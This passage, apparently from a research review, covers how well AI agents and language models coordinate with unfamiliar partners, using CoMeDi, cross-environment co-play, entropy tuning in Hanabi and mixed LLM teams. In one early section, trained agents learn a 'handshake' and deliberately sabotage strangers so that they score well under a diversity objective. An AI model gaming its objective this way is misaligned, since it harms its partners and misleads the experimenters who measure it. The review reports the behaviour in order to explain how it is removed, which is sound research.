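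### Searching for incompatible conventions

CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, does not leave the variety of partners to chance. It starts with one convention from ordinary self-play and then looks for others that do not work with those it already has. Each new policy π is trained to maximise

J(π, π) − α J(π, π*) + β M(π, π*)

where π* is the existing convention that π works best with. The first term rewards good self-play, and the second penalizes a good score with π*. The third, explained below, rewards cooperation in games that mix the two conventions. The weights α and β set how much the last two terms count.

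Scoring compatibility this way ignores differences that do not affect how well partners work together. Two cooks may take different routes to the same pot and still work well together. A method that looked only for different actions would count these routes as separate conventions.

However, penalizing an agent for succeeding with strangers encourages it to sabotage them. In one example, a cook puts a plate in an unusual place at the start of the game. A partner trained with it will pick the plate up. If the partner leaves the plate there, the cook does nothing for the rest of the game. This "handshake" barely lowers the intact team's score. The cook therefore scores well in self-play and badly in cross-play, even if it and the stranger would otherwise divide the work in the same way.

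Such a gap would mislead an experimenter, because the score falls just as it would if two conventions clashed, even though the newcomer lacks only the password. Agents trained with saboteurs would also learn little about how real partners behave.

The third term removes the incentive for sabotage by using mixed games. Each game opens with a random number of moves that combine self-play and cross-play, and then the agent plays with its own partner for the normal reward. The agent can no longer conclude from a plate left on the counter that its partner is a stranger, so sabotage would often hurt its own team.

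A small game called Balance Beam shows the effect. Two players stand on a line with five positions and must both move every turn, earning a reward when they land on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty.

| Weight β on mixed games | Self-play score | Cross-play games in which a player steps off | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | 16% | 0% |
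| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0% | 24% |

With no weight on mixed games, agents deliberately moved off the line in about one in six games with an unfamiliar partner. They also scored below the perfect 2 in self-play, probably because they used some moves to identify each other. At the highest weight, the second convention produced exactly the same play as the first in about a quarter of cross-play games, and the average cross-play score rose from 0.200 to 0.632. The two conventions were still largely different, but less so than at a weight of 0.5.

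After the search, a single agent learns to imitate all the conventions while also practising in self-play. In Coordination Ring, 25 people averaged 3.68 with the CoMeDi agent, 2.48 with an agent whose conventions came from a search without mixed games, 2.08 with an ordinary self-play agent, and 3.25 with an expert human partner. The first two agents differed only in the weight on mixed games, so preventing sabotage accounts for much of the benefit here. The CoMeDi agent's lead over the expert is less certain (p = 0.045).

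### Varying the kitchen

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept the partner the same and changed the task. An agent trained in self-play in one kitchen can succeed by repeating a fixed routine. If the kitchen changes every game, the agent has to work out what to do from the layout and its partner's actions, which may also prepare it to work with new partners.

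Researchers first tried cross-environment training in a game in which two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and must occupy different green squares. When the layout is fixed, agents from one training run might learn that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down, while agents from another run learn the reverse. The researchers instead moved the agents and the green squares at the start of every training game and excluded the fixed layout.

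Agents trained on varied grids averaged 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a fixed grid they had never seen, where a perfect score is 0.955. They beat agents trained on that grid by ordinary self-play and by fictitious co-play. Scores are fractions of a nominal 200 points. Agents lose 1 point per step and gain 3 for each step on which both are in place, a net gain of 2. A perfect agent, which takes three steps to get there, therefore scores −3 + 97 × 2 = 191 points in 100 steps.

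In this game, then, the team did not need the original agents' choice of up or down to get a high score. Agents that had practised with only one partner could still respond to a stranger's choice.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates new kitchens by taking the walls of the five standard ones, moving the pots, onions, plates and serving areas, and rotating the result. It can produce about 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens in which cooks can complete the task. They trained agents with every method for three billion timesteps to make the comparison fair. When playing with people, their agents scored higher than agents trained with populations of partners, and participants rated them the most cooperative of the agents compared.

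A later study, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, qualifies this result using a foraging game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained only on varied grids coped with new goal positions but scored lower with new partners. When both the goal positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied grids and varied partners.

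The kitchen experiments also show that training on varied tasks does not prevent self-play agents from forming different conventions. In one situation in the Coordination Ring kitchen, some agents trained on many kitchens preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

The paper's own method, cross-environment co-play, varies both the partners and the environments. In the Overcooked experiments, six self-play agents first learn across many kitchens, and the researchers keep early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then trains with these 18 partners, again in changing kitchens. It also has to predict the next state of the game, which it cannot do well without anticipating its partner's move. Without this prediction task, cross-play scores were clearly lower. Jha and colleagues had earlier tried combining varied partners and kitchens using standard networks, with little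 success.

The new agents had the highest average cross-play score across the five standard kitchens, even though they had not trained in any of them and most of the other agents had. In 100 other new kitchens, agents trained in a single layout failed almost completely. The new agents also scored highest with 73 human players in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and the players found them more adaptable and less frustrating.

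They also adjusted to their partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, an agent paired with a capable partner usually put its onion in the nearest pot. With a weaker partner, it was more likely to use the onion to fill the other pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

The most varied set of partners did not produce the best agent. The researchers measured variety with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero if all agents would act alike in the same situation. They found a value of 0.429 for CoMeDi's partners and 0.299 for their own. The comparison is imperfect because CoMeDi trained in one kitchen at a time, but it suggests that experience of different situations can make up for a narrower range of partners.

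### An ordinary training setting

Most of these methods assume that ordinary self-play makes agents incompatible with new partners. Forkel and Foerster found that, in Hanabi, this depends heavily on the size of the reward for keeping actions random, which researchers usually choose without new partners in mind. They increased this reward in independent PPO, a standard method in which each agent improves its own policy by trial and error.

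The measure of randomness is entropy. If an agent chooses its possible actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of its choice is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. A coefficient α sets how strongly training pushes towards higher entropy. Forkel and Foerster raised α from the usual 0.01 to 0.05. After training, they removed the randomness by having agents always take their most probable action.

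A one-move game shows why this can help. Each player chooses A, B or C, and both receive the number in the table.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary self-play settles on A or B, so agents trained separately earn 2 half the time and lose 2 the other half. If a high coefficient keeps a player choosing A and B with equal probability p, its partner earns 2p − 2p + (1 − 2p) = 1 − 2p by choosing A or B and 1 by choosing C. C is therefore the best reply, and it becomes the most probable action in every training run.

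Forkel and Foerster prove that every finite cooperative game has a threshold for α. Above it, training can come to rest at only one policy, reaches it from any starting point, and treats symmetrical actions alike. The proof makes three assumptions that practical training does not meet:

- The policy has a separate adjustable number for every action after every possible history, which is impossible in a game as large as Hanabi.
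- The learner knows exactly which direction improves the policy, where real agents estimate it from a sample of games.
- Learning proceeds continuously, not in steps of a certain size.

An earlier version of the theorem also covered noisy estimates and ordinary steps. Forkel and Foerster found a mistake in the proof of that part and now offer it only as a conjecture.

The incentive to act randomly must also apply to each choice separately. If agents earned a bonus for the total randomness in a game, they would try to reach situations with many options. Suppose a score of 2 in the game above led to a second round with ten pointless actions. Players could then earn a larger entropy bonus by mostly agreeing on A or mostly agreeing on B, so the bonus would encourage the split it was meant to prevent.

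In practice, the higher coefficient worked very well in Hanabi. The table gives average scores for agents with the same network design. In cross-play with more than two players, every team member came from a different training run.

| Players | Low entropy: self-play | Low entropy: cross-play | Higher entropy: self-play | Higher entropy: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
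| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The higher coefficient was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. In four-player games, the score for teams of agents trained separately rose from almost zero to within a quarter of a point of the score for teams trained together. With two players, the cross-play score was slightly above the 24.30 that Forkel and Foerster obtained with their own version of off-belief learning. With five players, a different network design raised the cross-play score further, to 23.59.

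Other routine settings also affected compatibility, including λ, which sets how much an agent relies on the rewards that followed an action rather than on its own estimate of future rewards. With two players and α at 0.05, lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.5 left the self-play score at about 24.4 but reduced cross-play from 24.48 to 7.94, and scores varied widely between pairs. Forkel and Foerster suggest that biased estimates may lead agents to favour one of several equivalent actions. Agents without a memory needed a much higher α to become compatible, perhaps because each of their moves has to convey more information.

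In Overcooked, mixed pairs also caught up with intact teams as the coefficient rose. In some kitchens, the mixed pairs' scores were still improving at 0.50, fifty times the usual value. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap closed only when the agents acted so randomly that they could no longer learn to play well.

Two counterexamples show why high entropy doesn't ensure that strangers coordinate well. In the first, both players earn 3 for matching on A, 3 for matching on B, 2 for matching on C, and nothing otherwise. Strangers should choose C, because picking between A and B at random earns them an average of 1.5. But with a partner who chooses almost at random, A and B each earn about 3 × ⅓ = 1, and C earns about 0.67. High entropy therefore makes A and B equally attractive, and both more attractive than C. For the same reason, high entropy would not lead players to the 0.9 lever.

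The second is a version of the Cat and Dog game in which either player can bail out for 1 point. Suppose the pair loses 3 points for removing the barrier, and Bob, once he sees the animal, names it correctly with probability r. The pair then earns 20r − 13 on average, which beats bailing out if r is above 0.7. Agents trained with coefficients from 8.1 to 8.5 learned to remove the barrier and earned 7 points. If the pair loses 8 points instead, Bob has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time, and he is less reliable than that when training keeps his choices random. With the 8-point penalty, no coefficient that Forkel and Foerster tried led strangers to the best safe choice, which is worth 2 points. They point out that other-play and off-belief learning would find it.

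### How much of the collapse came from training settings

In two-player Hanabi with PPO, the choice of entropy coefficient seems to explain nearly all of the gap between the scores of intact teams and those of teams with a new partner. When Forkel and Foerster changed the coefficient, the gap fell from 9.06 points to 0.03, while the intact teams' scores barely changed. A collapse with a new partner at the usual setting is therefore weak evidence that the game requires private habits.

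The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each setting had only four training runs. In another set of four runs with apparently the same low coefficient and λ, the cross-play average was 22.78, not 15.45. The result doesn't explain why Hu and colleagues' original agents, which learned by a different method, scored 2.52 points. But routine choices about network design and card prediction also had a large influence on those agents' scores.

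It is also unclear why the extra randomness helped. An agent that often acts at random encounters more situations in training, and it also loses a reason to favour one convention. The Hanabi scores cannot separate these effects. Because all the training runs arrive at much the same policy, agents from different runs may succeed together only because they have learned the same habits. Their high cross-play scores therefore do not show that they could work with a person or with an agent trained in another way.

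In Overcooked, the cross-environment co-play agents were trained with an entropy coefficient of 0.005. Coefficients are not directly comparable between experiments with different reward scales, but Forkel and Foerster's results suggest that researchers should also tune them for cross-play, for every method they compare. Otherwise, a new method may beat self-play agents that could have done better with a different coefficient.

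### What compatibility costs

Training agents to work with new partners need not lower a team's best score by much. In two-player Hanabi, other-play and higher entropy each lower the score by less than a tenth of a point. First-level off-belief learning lowers it by about three points, which higher levels recover but with more computation. On the same type of processor, one training run took more than 40 hours with PPO and more than 240 hours with six levels of off-belief learning. Population-based methods have to train all the partners before they can start training the agent that will join new teams.

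The loss is larger in games where a team can do well only by agreeing on something arbitrary. In the Cat and Dog game from the previous section, removing the barrier halves the score. Doing so is sensible for strangers who meet once, but it wastes points if they will play together for longer.

Suppose they play ten rounds. Removing the barrier every time earns 10 × 5 = 50 points. If they try a code instead, they are equally likely to be right or wrong in the first round, so that round earns nothing on average. If they are wrong, one of them can switch to the other code. Either way, they then earn 10 points in each of the remaining nine rounds, for an average total of 90.

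First-level off-belief learning would miss this opportunity because Bob treats Alice's earlier signals as random. Even nine successes in a row would not persuade him that the light means anything, so Alice would keep taking the penalty for removing the barrier.

Other-play agents with a memory could learn to try a code, because the labels stay the same throughout a game. But they would also need to agree on who switches after a mistake. "Alice switches" and "Bob switches" work equally well, and neither is a relabelled version of the other, so training runs may settle on different rules. If both players switch, or neither does, they will be wrong in every later round.

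## Replacing members in teams of language models

Most of the agents in the previous sections learned a single game by playing it many times. A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can join a game after reading its rules. It has usually not trained with its future teammates, so two models from different companies have had no chance to form a private code. But they have learned from much of the same text and may share habits from it, such as putting things in alphabetical order. In many tasks they can also talk to each other, which the cooks in Overcooked cannot.

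Language models are easy to exchange in some tasks. In others, pairs of different models fail as badly as paired self-play agents from different training runs, and some models fail even when paired with copies of themselves.

### What counts as self-play

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tests two ways of using a language model. A text agent reads the rules, its role and what has happened so far, and replies with its next move. A code agent reads only the rules and writes a program that plays both roles. Both prompts describe how cross-play works and include an instruction to aim for a high cross-play score.

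For code agents, writing one program corresponds to one training run, which gives three scores:

- In self-play, the two halves of one program play together.
- In cross-play within a model, two programs that the same model wrote separately exchange halves.
- In cross-play between models, the two programs come from different models.

For text agents, self-play means that two copies of a model take one role each. This is a harder test than it sounds because the copies have to arrive at the same signal separately, much like two training runs, whereas a code agent can make sure that both its players use the same one. The copies have never worked together, so they are not an intact team in the sense of the earlier sections.

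### Cat and Dog with language models

The study used nine small games, including the Cat and Dog game, where Alice can secure 5 points by removing the barrier or gamble on 10 by signalling with the light. Five models each wrote six programs for this game. The table gives their average scores.

| Model | Self-play | Cross-play within the model | Cross-play with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
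| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Mean | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 evidently each chose nearly the same signal in every program they wrote. An experimenter who replaced a partner only with another program from the same model would have found no loss, but replacing it with one from a different model wiped out the whole score. The figures in the middle column come from only three pairs of programs per model, so much of Claude Opus 4.5's −7.50 may be due to chance.

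Many programs relied on alphabetical order, but not all in the same way. "Cat" comes before "dog", so a program can reasonably give the cat the first signal. If the signals are the words "on" and "off", the first is probably "on". But a programmer who thinks of a switch as 0 for off and 1 for on will start with "off". The order also depends on the language, because in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

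Text agents had similar trouble. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro was Alice and GPT-5.2 was Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that nothing favoured one meaning of the light over the other, but then treated "on" for a cat as the usual choice. GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog and called that natural too. Gemini used its convention consistently enough to coordinate with itself, but not with the other models.

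The researchers put each model in the same situation 100 times to see what it tended to do. Grok 4.1 Fast turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75 per cent of the time, but only about 5 per cent of the time after the researchers told the models that the partner was an identical copy.

Giving up the safe 5 points when playing with a copy could be sensible, since a code that both copies share would earn 10. But GPT-5.2 now turned the light on for either animal, so its copy had to guess. The model acted as if they shared a convention, but they didn't. In ordinary games between copies, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50. Replacing one of two Grok agents could hardly have lowered the score, because the pair was already failing.

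Stronger models did not reliably do better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually followed the best policy for strangers, which is to remove the barrier as Alice and to bail out as Bob when they see only the light. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier in only 6 to 11 per cent of trials, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed, while Claude Opus 5 went from zero at the lowest reasoning setting to 74 per cent at the highest.

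### When shared habits help

In some games, the habits language models learn from shared text are enough for them to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. One test of this used two versions of Tiny Hanabi, a game with two cards and three actions. The first player sees card 1 or card 2 and chooses A, B or C. The second player has its own card, sees the first player's choice and responds.

In the symmetrical version, the first player can use A for card 1 and C for card 2, or the other way round, and either code can earn 10 points. Playing B guarantees 8 points without a code. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 together, close to their 9.87 in self-play. Nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. Zero-shot coordination methods that cannot use the names of cards and actions would have scored 8.

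In the original version, only the reverse code, A for card 2 and C for card 1, always earns 10. Two agents that reason only from the rewards should both find it. But some models still seemed to favor the alphabetical code, and pairs of programs by different models averaged 6.48, compared with 9.48 in self-play.

The same study also included a lever game in which one lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and another had a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one that paid more. Either choice would be reasonable with a partner that reasoned the same way.

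The high cross-play score in the symmetrical game comes from a habit that all five models share, rather than from any particular pair or model. The high score would probably disappear if one player read the rules with different names for the cards.

### Agreeing on principles in advance

The researchers then gave every agent the same short set of written principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. The principles instruct agents to avoid actions that rely on an arbitrary convention. An agent can recognise such a convention by checking whether an equivalent signal would have worked as well, or whether two similar players could have swapped roles. As in other-play and off-belief learning, the developers agree on a general rule and leave the details of each game open.

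The principles worked very well for text agents in the Cat and Dog game. The researchers paired four models, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, in every combination. Without the principles, average scores ranged from −1 to 7. With them, every pairing earned exactly 5 points in every game, though each pairing played only five games. Showing the agents examples of good coordination in three other games did not have this effect.

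An agent that follows the principles is only partly safe with a partner that does not. When it plays Alice, it removes the barrier, so almost any Bob can name the animal. But it may still see a light it cannot interpret when it plays Bob, and its best option is then to bail out for a reward of 0.5.

The principles can also prevent useful agreements. In a ten-round version of the game, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.80 points and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.71, because they tried a signal and kept it if it worked. When given the principles, copies of both models took the safe option in every round and scored 50. The paper compares this with off-belief learning, which would also ignore a code that had formed during play.

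In another game, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn, so one of them, it doesn't matter which, has to wait. Agents with the principles avoided choosing a leader, so sometimes both waited. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 30 per cent of games with the principles and 14 per cent without. The principles still raised their average score from about −150 to −16, because waiting loses far fewer points than a collapse.

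In a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks, the principles did not raise the scores of text agents. Pairs often failed because one player assumed that its partner would hint only at cards worth playing, but the partner had no such rule. Avoiding every convention helps little here, since a good hint has to convey more than its literal meaning.

The researchers also let a language model search for better principles. The resulting version was about two thirds shorter than the hand-written one and told agents to prefer actions that make sense under several readings of the situation. It improved the self-play scores of Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent more than the hand-written version did, but gains for other models were modest.

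### Mixed teams in a survival game

The games described so far last a few moves and allow little or no conversation. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) placed three agents in ALEM, a large simulated world where they explore, craft tools, trade and fight. The agents can send messages to the whole team and keep private notes.

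Some tasks in ALEM need only one agent. Others are handovers, in which one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a short time, or synchronous tasks, in which two or three agents must act on the same target at the same time. The researchers report basic and coordination rewards separately, each as a percentage of the maximum.

The first teams each consisted of three copies of one model. On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8 per cent of the basic reward and 17.5 per cent of the coordination reward. GPT-5.4 came fairly close on basic tasks, with 11.8 per cent, but earned only 4.2 per cent for coordination. It therefore had difficulty with teamwork even when its partners were copies of itself.

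The researchers then tried six mixed teams and compared each with the average of its members' single-model teams. All six earned less coordination reward than that average, with a mean shortfall of 3.3 percentage points. Five of the six earned more basic reward, and the mean gain was 1.1 points. The table also lists the lowest coordination score among the members' single-model teams, because the weakest participant may limit how well a joint task goes. Some mixed-team scores are calculated from the published differences.

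| Warrior, forager and miner | Average of single-model teams | Lowest single-model team | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 7.2 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 27B | 9.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B | 6.7 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 11.9 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
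| Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 8.8 | 8.6 |

The first three mixed teams did better than their weakest member's own team, so a weak partner could explain their losses even if the members' habits didn't clash. Only the fifth team scored far below all its members' own teams, at 5.0. The sixth team, with the same three models in different roles, scored 8.6.

In this setting, a specialist always succeeds at the tasks reserved for its role, while other agents succeed one time in ten. Moving Gemini from warrior to miner therefore changes which tasks the strongest model can do reliably, as well as which agents it has to work with.

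The team receives the reward for each achievement once, whichever member unlocks it. Basic reward may have risen because members with different strengths could add to one another's results, which is harder when a task needs them all at once.

Tessera and colleagues call these results initial evidence. They ran ten games per mixed team and twenty for the all-Gemma team. The confidence interval for Gemini's own team runs from 13.5 to 21.5 per cent, which is wider than most of the differences between mixed and single-model teams. Losing all six comparisons would be unlikely if each were a coin toss, but four of them use the same Gemini score. If luck made that score slightly too high, all four mixed teams would look worse by comparison.

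### Hanabi without a collapse

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, found no such loss in Hanabi. They compared 17 language models in teams of two to five, then mixed two models of different strength. In the mixed-team test, the game engine did not tell agents what they could deduce about their cards, so the agents had to work it out themselves and keep written notes from turn to turn.

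Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points out of 25, and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. When one Grok 3 Mini joined one to four o4-mini agents, the average was between the two. The researchers report a gain of about 1.7 points over o4-mini alone, even when Grok 3 Mini took only a fifth of the turns. If self-play agents such as those of Hu and colleagues had been mixed this way, they would have scored far below both original teams.

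One reason may be that these models had few private conventions to lose. First-level off-belief learning agents average about 20.9 points in two-player games without private conventions. A team that scores 11 or 15 is probably losing most of its points to poor deductions and risky plays. If a newcomer makes fewer of these mistakes, the team improves, whatever the newcomer's habits.

Ramesh and colleagues' scoring also makes a collapse harder to see, because teams keep their points after losing all three lives, whereas the published rules would give them zero. In the small Hanabi game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, players have only one life, so a single misread hint can end the game.

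The result also covers only one pair of models, with ten games for each team size. The researchers describe it as preliminary and suggest testing many more combinations.

### Two models in a maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) compared models working alone, with a copy of themselves and with a different model in *The Collaboration Gap*. They used mazes of 6 by 6 squares and gave each agent a map with about half the squares hidden, so that the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could discuss the maze freely but had to agree on each move before making it.

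Another model extracted the agreed route from the conversation. The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest path from start to goal and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. If the shortest path takes eight steps and the pair stops two steps from the goal, the score is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

The study also tested single agents with either the full map or both half-maps, to check whether poor maze-solving alone explained failures. About half of the 32 models solved nearly all the mazes with the full map. About a third did clearly worse with two half-maps. Almost all models scored significantly lower when two copies of the same model each held one half-map.

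Copies of a model can misunderstand each other over something as simple as coordinates, even though they have the same training and can ask each other questions. In one conversation between two Grok 3 agents, the first wrote the row before the column and the second assumed the opposite order. Neither noticed at first because the start and goal, (1,1) and (5,5), are the same in either order.

Mixed pairs usually scored no higher than the stronger model did with a copy of itself. Some pairs, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini, scored lower than either model did with its own copy, so the weaker model's limitations cannot explain their whole loss. But Grok 3 Mini scored high with its own copy and nearly as high with a range of other partners. It challenged wrong moves and checked which squares the two agents disagreed about.

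OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini also did better together when o3 started the conversation, averaging 0.77 compared with 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini started. o3's opening message usually defined the coordinates, gave the maze's starting point and requested the missing squares. If GPT-4.1 mini opened with a vaguer message, o3 partly copied its style and planned only a few steps ahead.

The researchers replaced a partner in the middle of a task, a method they call relay inference. They let o3 and a weaker model talk for two, four, six or eight turns, and then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weaker model. A single opening message from o3 raised the weaker pair's score substantially. At that point o3 had seen only half of the maze, so it could not have given away the solution.

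They also tried the reverse, starting with two weak agents and then replacing one with o3. The later o3 joined, the less it could do to rescue the task. In this experiment, the benefit of having o3 on the team remained in the conversation after o3 left, and the harm from a poor start remained after o3 joined.

### Replacing a member after joint training

The models in the experiments above had not been trained as a team. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained several models to solve problems together by taking turns writing in a shared conversation. They updated one model at a time, which raised a problem similar to replacing a partner, because after each update the other models received slightly different messages from the ones they had trained with.

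If the researchers collect conversations once and then update all n models with them, the third model learns from messages that the first two would no longer write. The mismatch grows with every update. Xie and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the team improves, from which they subtract a penalty for such changes. Suppose each update may change a model by at most δ, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure. The part of the penalty that depends on team size is then proportional to

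- n√δ if they collect new conversations before each update, and
- n(n + 1)√δ / 2 if they reuse the old ones.

The second penalty is twice the first with three models and 4.5 times the first with eight. In a test with eight small models, teams trained with new conversations solved 87.9 per cent of problems on a mathematics benchmark, while teams trained with old ones solved 58.7 per cent. The method with new conversations also limited the size of each update, so the difference does not come from the conversations alone.

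The researchers then tested a much larger change in a team of three models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). After 20 stages of training, they replaced the smallest model with Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. The team's score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, immediately fell by 18 per cent, then recovered gradually as training continued.

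Qwen3-8B was larger and newer than the model it replaced, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the drop. But it had to learn the format in which the team exchanged messages, so the drop may simply reflect an unexpected layout. Testing an untrained copy of the original small model in the same position would have helped to separate these two explanations.

In another run, they first trained the newcomer, Qwen3-8B, on 500 situations from the existing team's conversations until its responses stayed within the allowed distance of the old member's. This removed most of the drop, and the team later did better than one that started from scratch with the same remaining training. The newcomer's greater ability helped the team only after it had learned some of its predecessor's habits. But the mathematical guarantee covers only the updates after a replacement, and this result comes from a single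 replacement in one team.

### Members that do not communicate in words

Language models depend most on a particular partner when they communicate without text. Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, and some systems save the time of writing and reading messages by passing these numbers directly from one model to another. But different models use different internal representations, so an interface has to translate between them, and developers usually train it for one sender and one receiver.

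*LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested changing the sender while keeping the interface the same. The experiments used two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on mathematics problems (MATH) and text-based household tasks (ALFWorld). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Receiver | Original sender | New sender | No communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Qwen | 12.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
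| MATH | Llama | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 23.63 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| ALFWorld | Llama | 19.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With Qwen as the receiver, communication originally added 11.50 percentage points in mathematics (12.00 − 0.50). After the sender was replaced, it added 0.17 points, or 1.5 per cent of the original gain. Llama kept 10 per cent of its gain, and neither receiver kept any gain in the household tasks. The receiver and the interface had not changed, so the receivers could evidently make little or no use of the new sender's numbers.

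The researchers' solution, LatBridge, places a third model, the Bridge, between sender and receiver. One interface translates the sender's representation for the Bridge, and another translates the Bridge's output for the receiver. When developers replace the sender, they can keep the second interface and either train a new first interface or reuse one trained for the new sender in an earlier team. For ten models to communicate directly, developers need 90 interfaces, one for each ordered pair (10 × 9), but with the Bridge they need only 20, two per model.

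Across eight combinations of small models, LatBridge averaged 14.8 per cent accuracy in mathematics and 27.3 per cent in predicting the next household action. Communication works again, though at a low level. The sender's contribution is less clear, because the Bridge also receives the task prompt and might solve part of the problem itself. When a faster mode built the receiver's input from that prompt without having the Bridge write anything, average accuracy stayed the same or improved.

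### Which conditions go with collapse

Joint training makes a team more sensitive to a swap if its members come to rely on signals that outsiders do not know. The clearest example is Zhu and colleagues' pilot, where the interface fitted only one sender. Such reliance could plausibly explain the drop in Xie and colleagues' experiment too. But the Cat and Dog results show that a mixed pair can fail completely without any joint training if each model assumes that its partner shares a convention with it.

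Agents that can exchange more information have a chance to correct such assumptions, provided they use it. Alice can send only one of two signals with her light, and she can't explain what it means. In the maze, o3 could settle what the coordinates meant in its first message, while the two copies of Grok 3 could have done the same but didn't. In ALEM, when Tessera and colleagues stopped single-model teams from sending messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination reward fell from 17.5 to 5.3 per cent and Gemma 4 31B's fell from 8.8 to 3.8 per cent. The mixed teams still lost some coordination, even though they could send messages.

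This may be partly because models use the channel for different things. Gemini dealt with timing in 35.7 per cent of its messages and Gemma in 21.7 per cent. Gemini also wrote an ordered plan in about two thirds of its private notes, compared with a third for Gemma. An agent that plans several steps ahead may have trouble coordinating with a partner that reacts to the current situation, even when they understand each other's messages.

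Such mismatches do more harm when timing is tight. Single-model teams in ALEM generally did better on handovers than on tasks that required everyone to act at once. In the strictest kind of simultaneous task, where acting alone earns no reward, the best model got only 18 per cent of the available reward and the next best got 9 per cent. But a collapse can also happen when neither player has to hurry, as in the Cat and Dog game.

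The chance to recover from a mistake seems at least as important as timing. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 failed in 9 to 53 per cent of games that gave each player a single move, and in 0 to 16 per cent of games with several moves or rounds. The paper defines failure differently for each game, so the ranges are only roughly comparable. Still, two agents that block each other in a tunnel can try again, while a wrong guess about the animal ends the game. In Hanabi, Ramesh and colleagues' teams could likewise misread a hint or two and keep playing.

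These experiments differ in their models, tasks and scoring, so they cannot show how much each condition contributes. With ALEM, an experimenter could test this more directly by running the same mixed teams with and without messages, scoring handovers and synchronous tasks separately, and rotating the models through all the roles. If the loss grew without messages and appeared mainly in synchronous tasks, that would point to a failure to agree on a plan in time. If the loss moved with the weakest model as it changed roles, the cause would be that model's weakness.

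## Replacing members gradually, in human groups and artificial populations

When Xie and colleagues put a new model into their trained team, its score fell at first and then recovered as training continued. An experimenter who had stopped after the first few problems would have seen only the fall. Most substitution tests stop at that point, because they measure a newcomer at its first meeting with the team and give it little or no time to learn. They can show whether a stranger already fits in. To find out whether the team would pass its ways on to a stranger, researchers need a longer experiment in which they replace the members one at a time:

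1. Measure the team's score and record its conventions, such as which signal it uses for which meaning.
2. Replace one member with a novice.
3. Measure the score at once, before anybody has adapted.
4. Let the team continue and learn, then measure the score again and compare its conventions with the original ones.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no original member is left.

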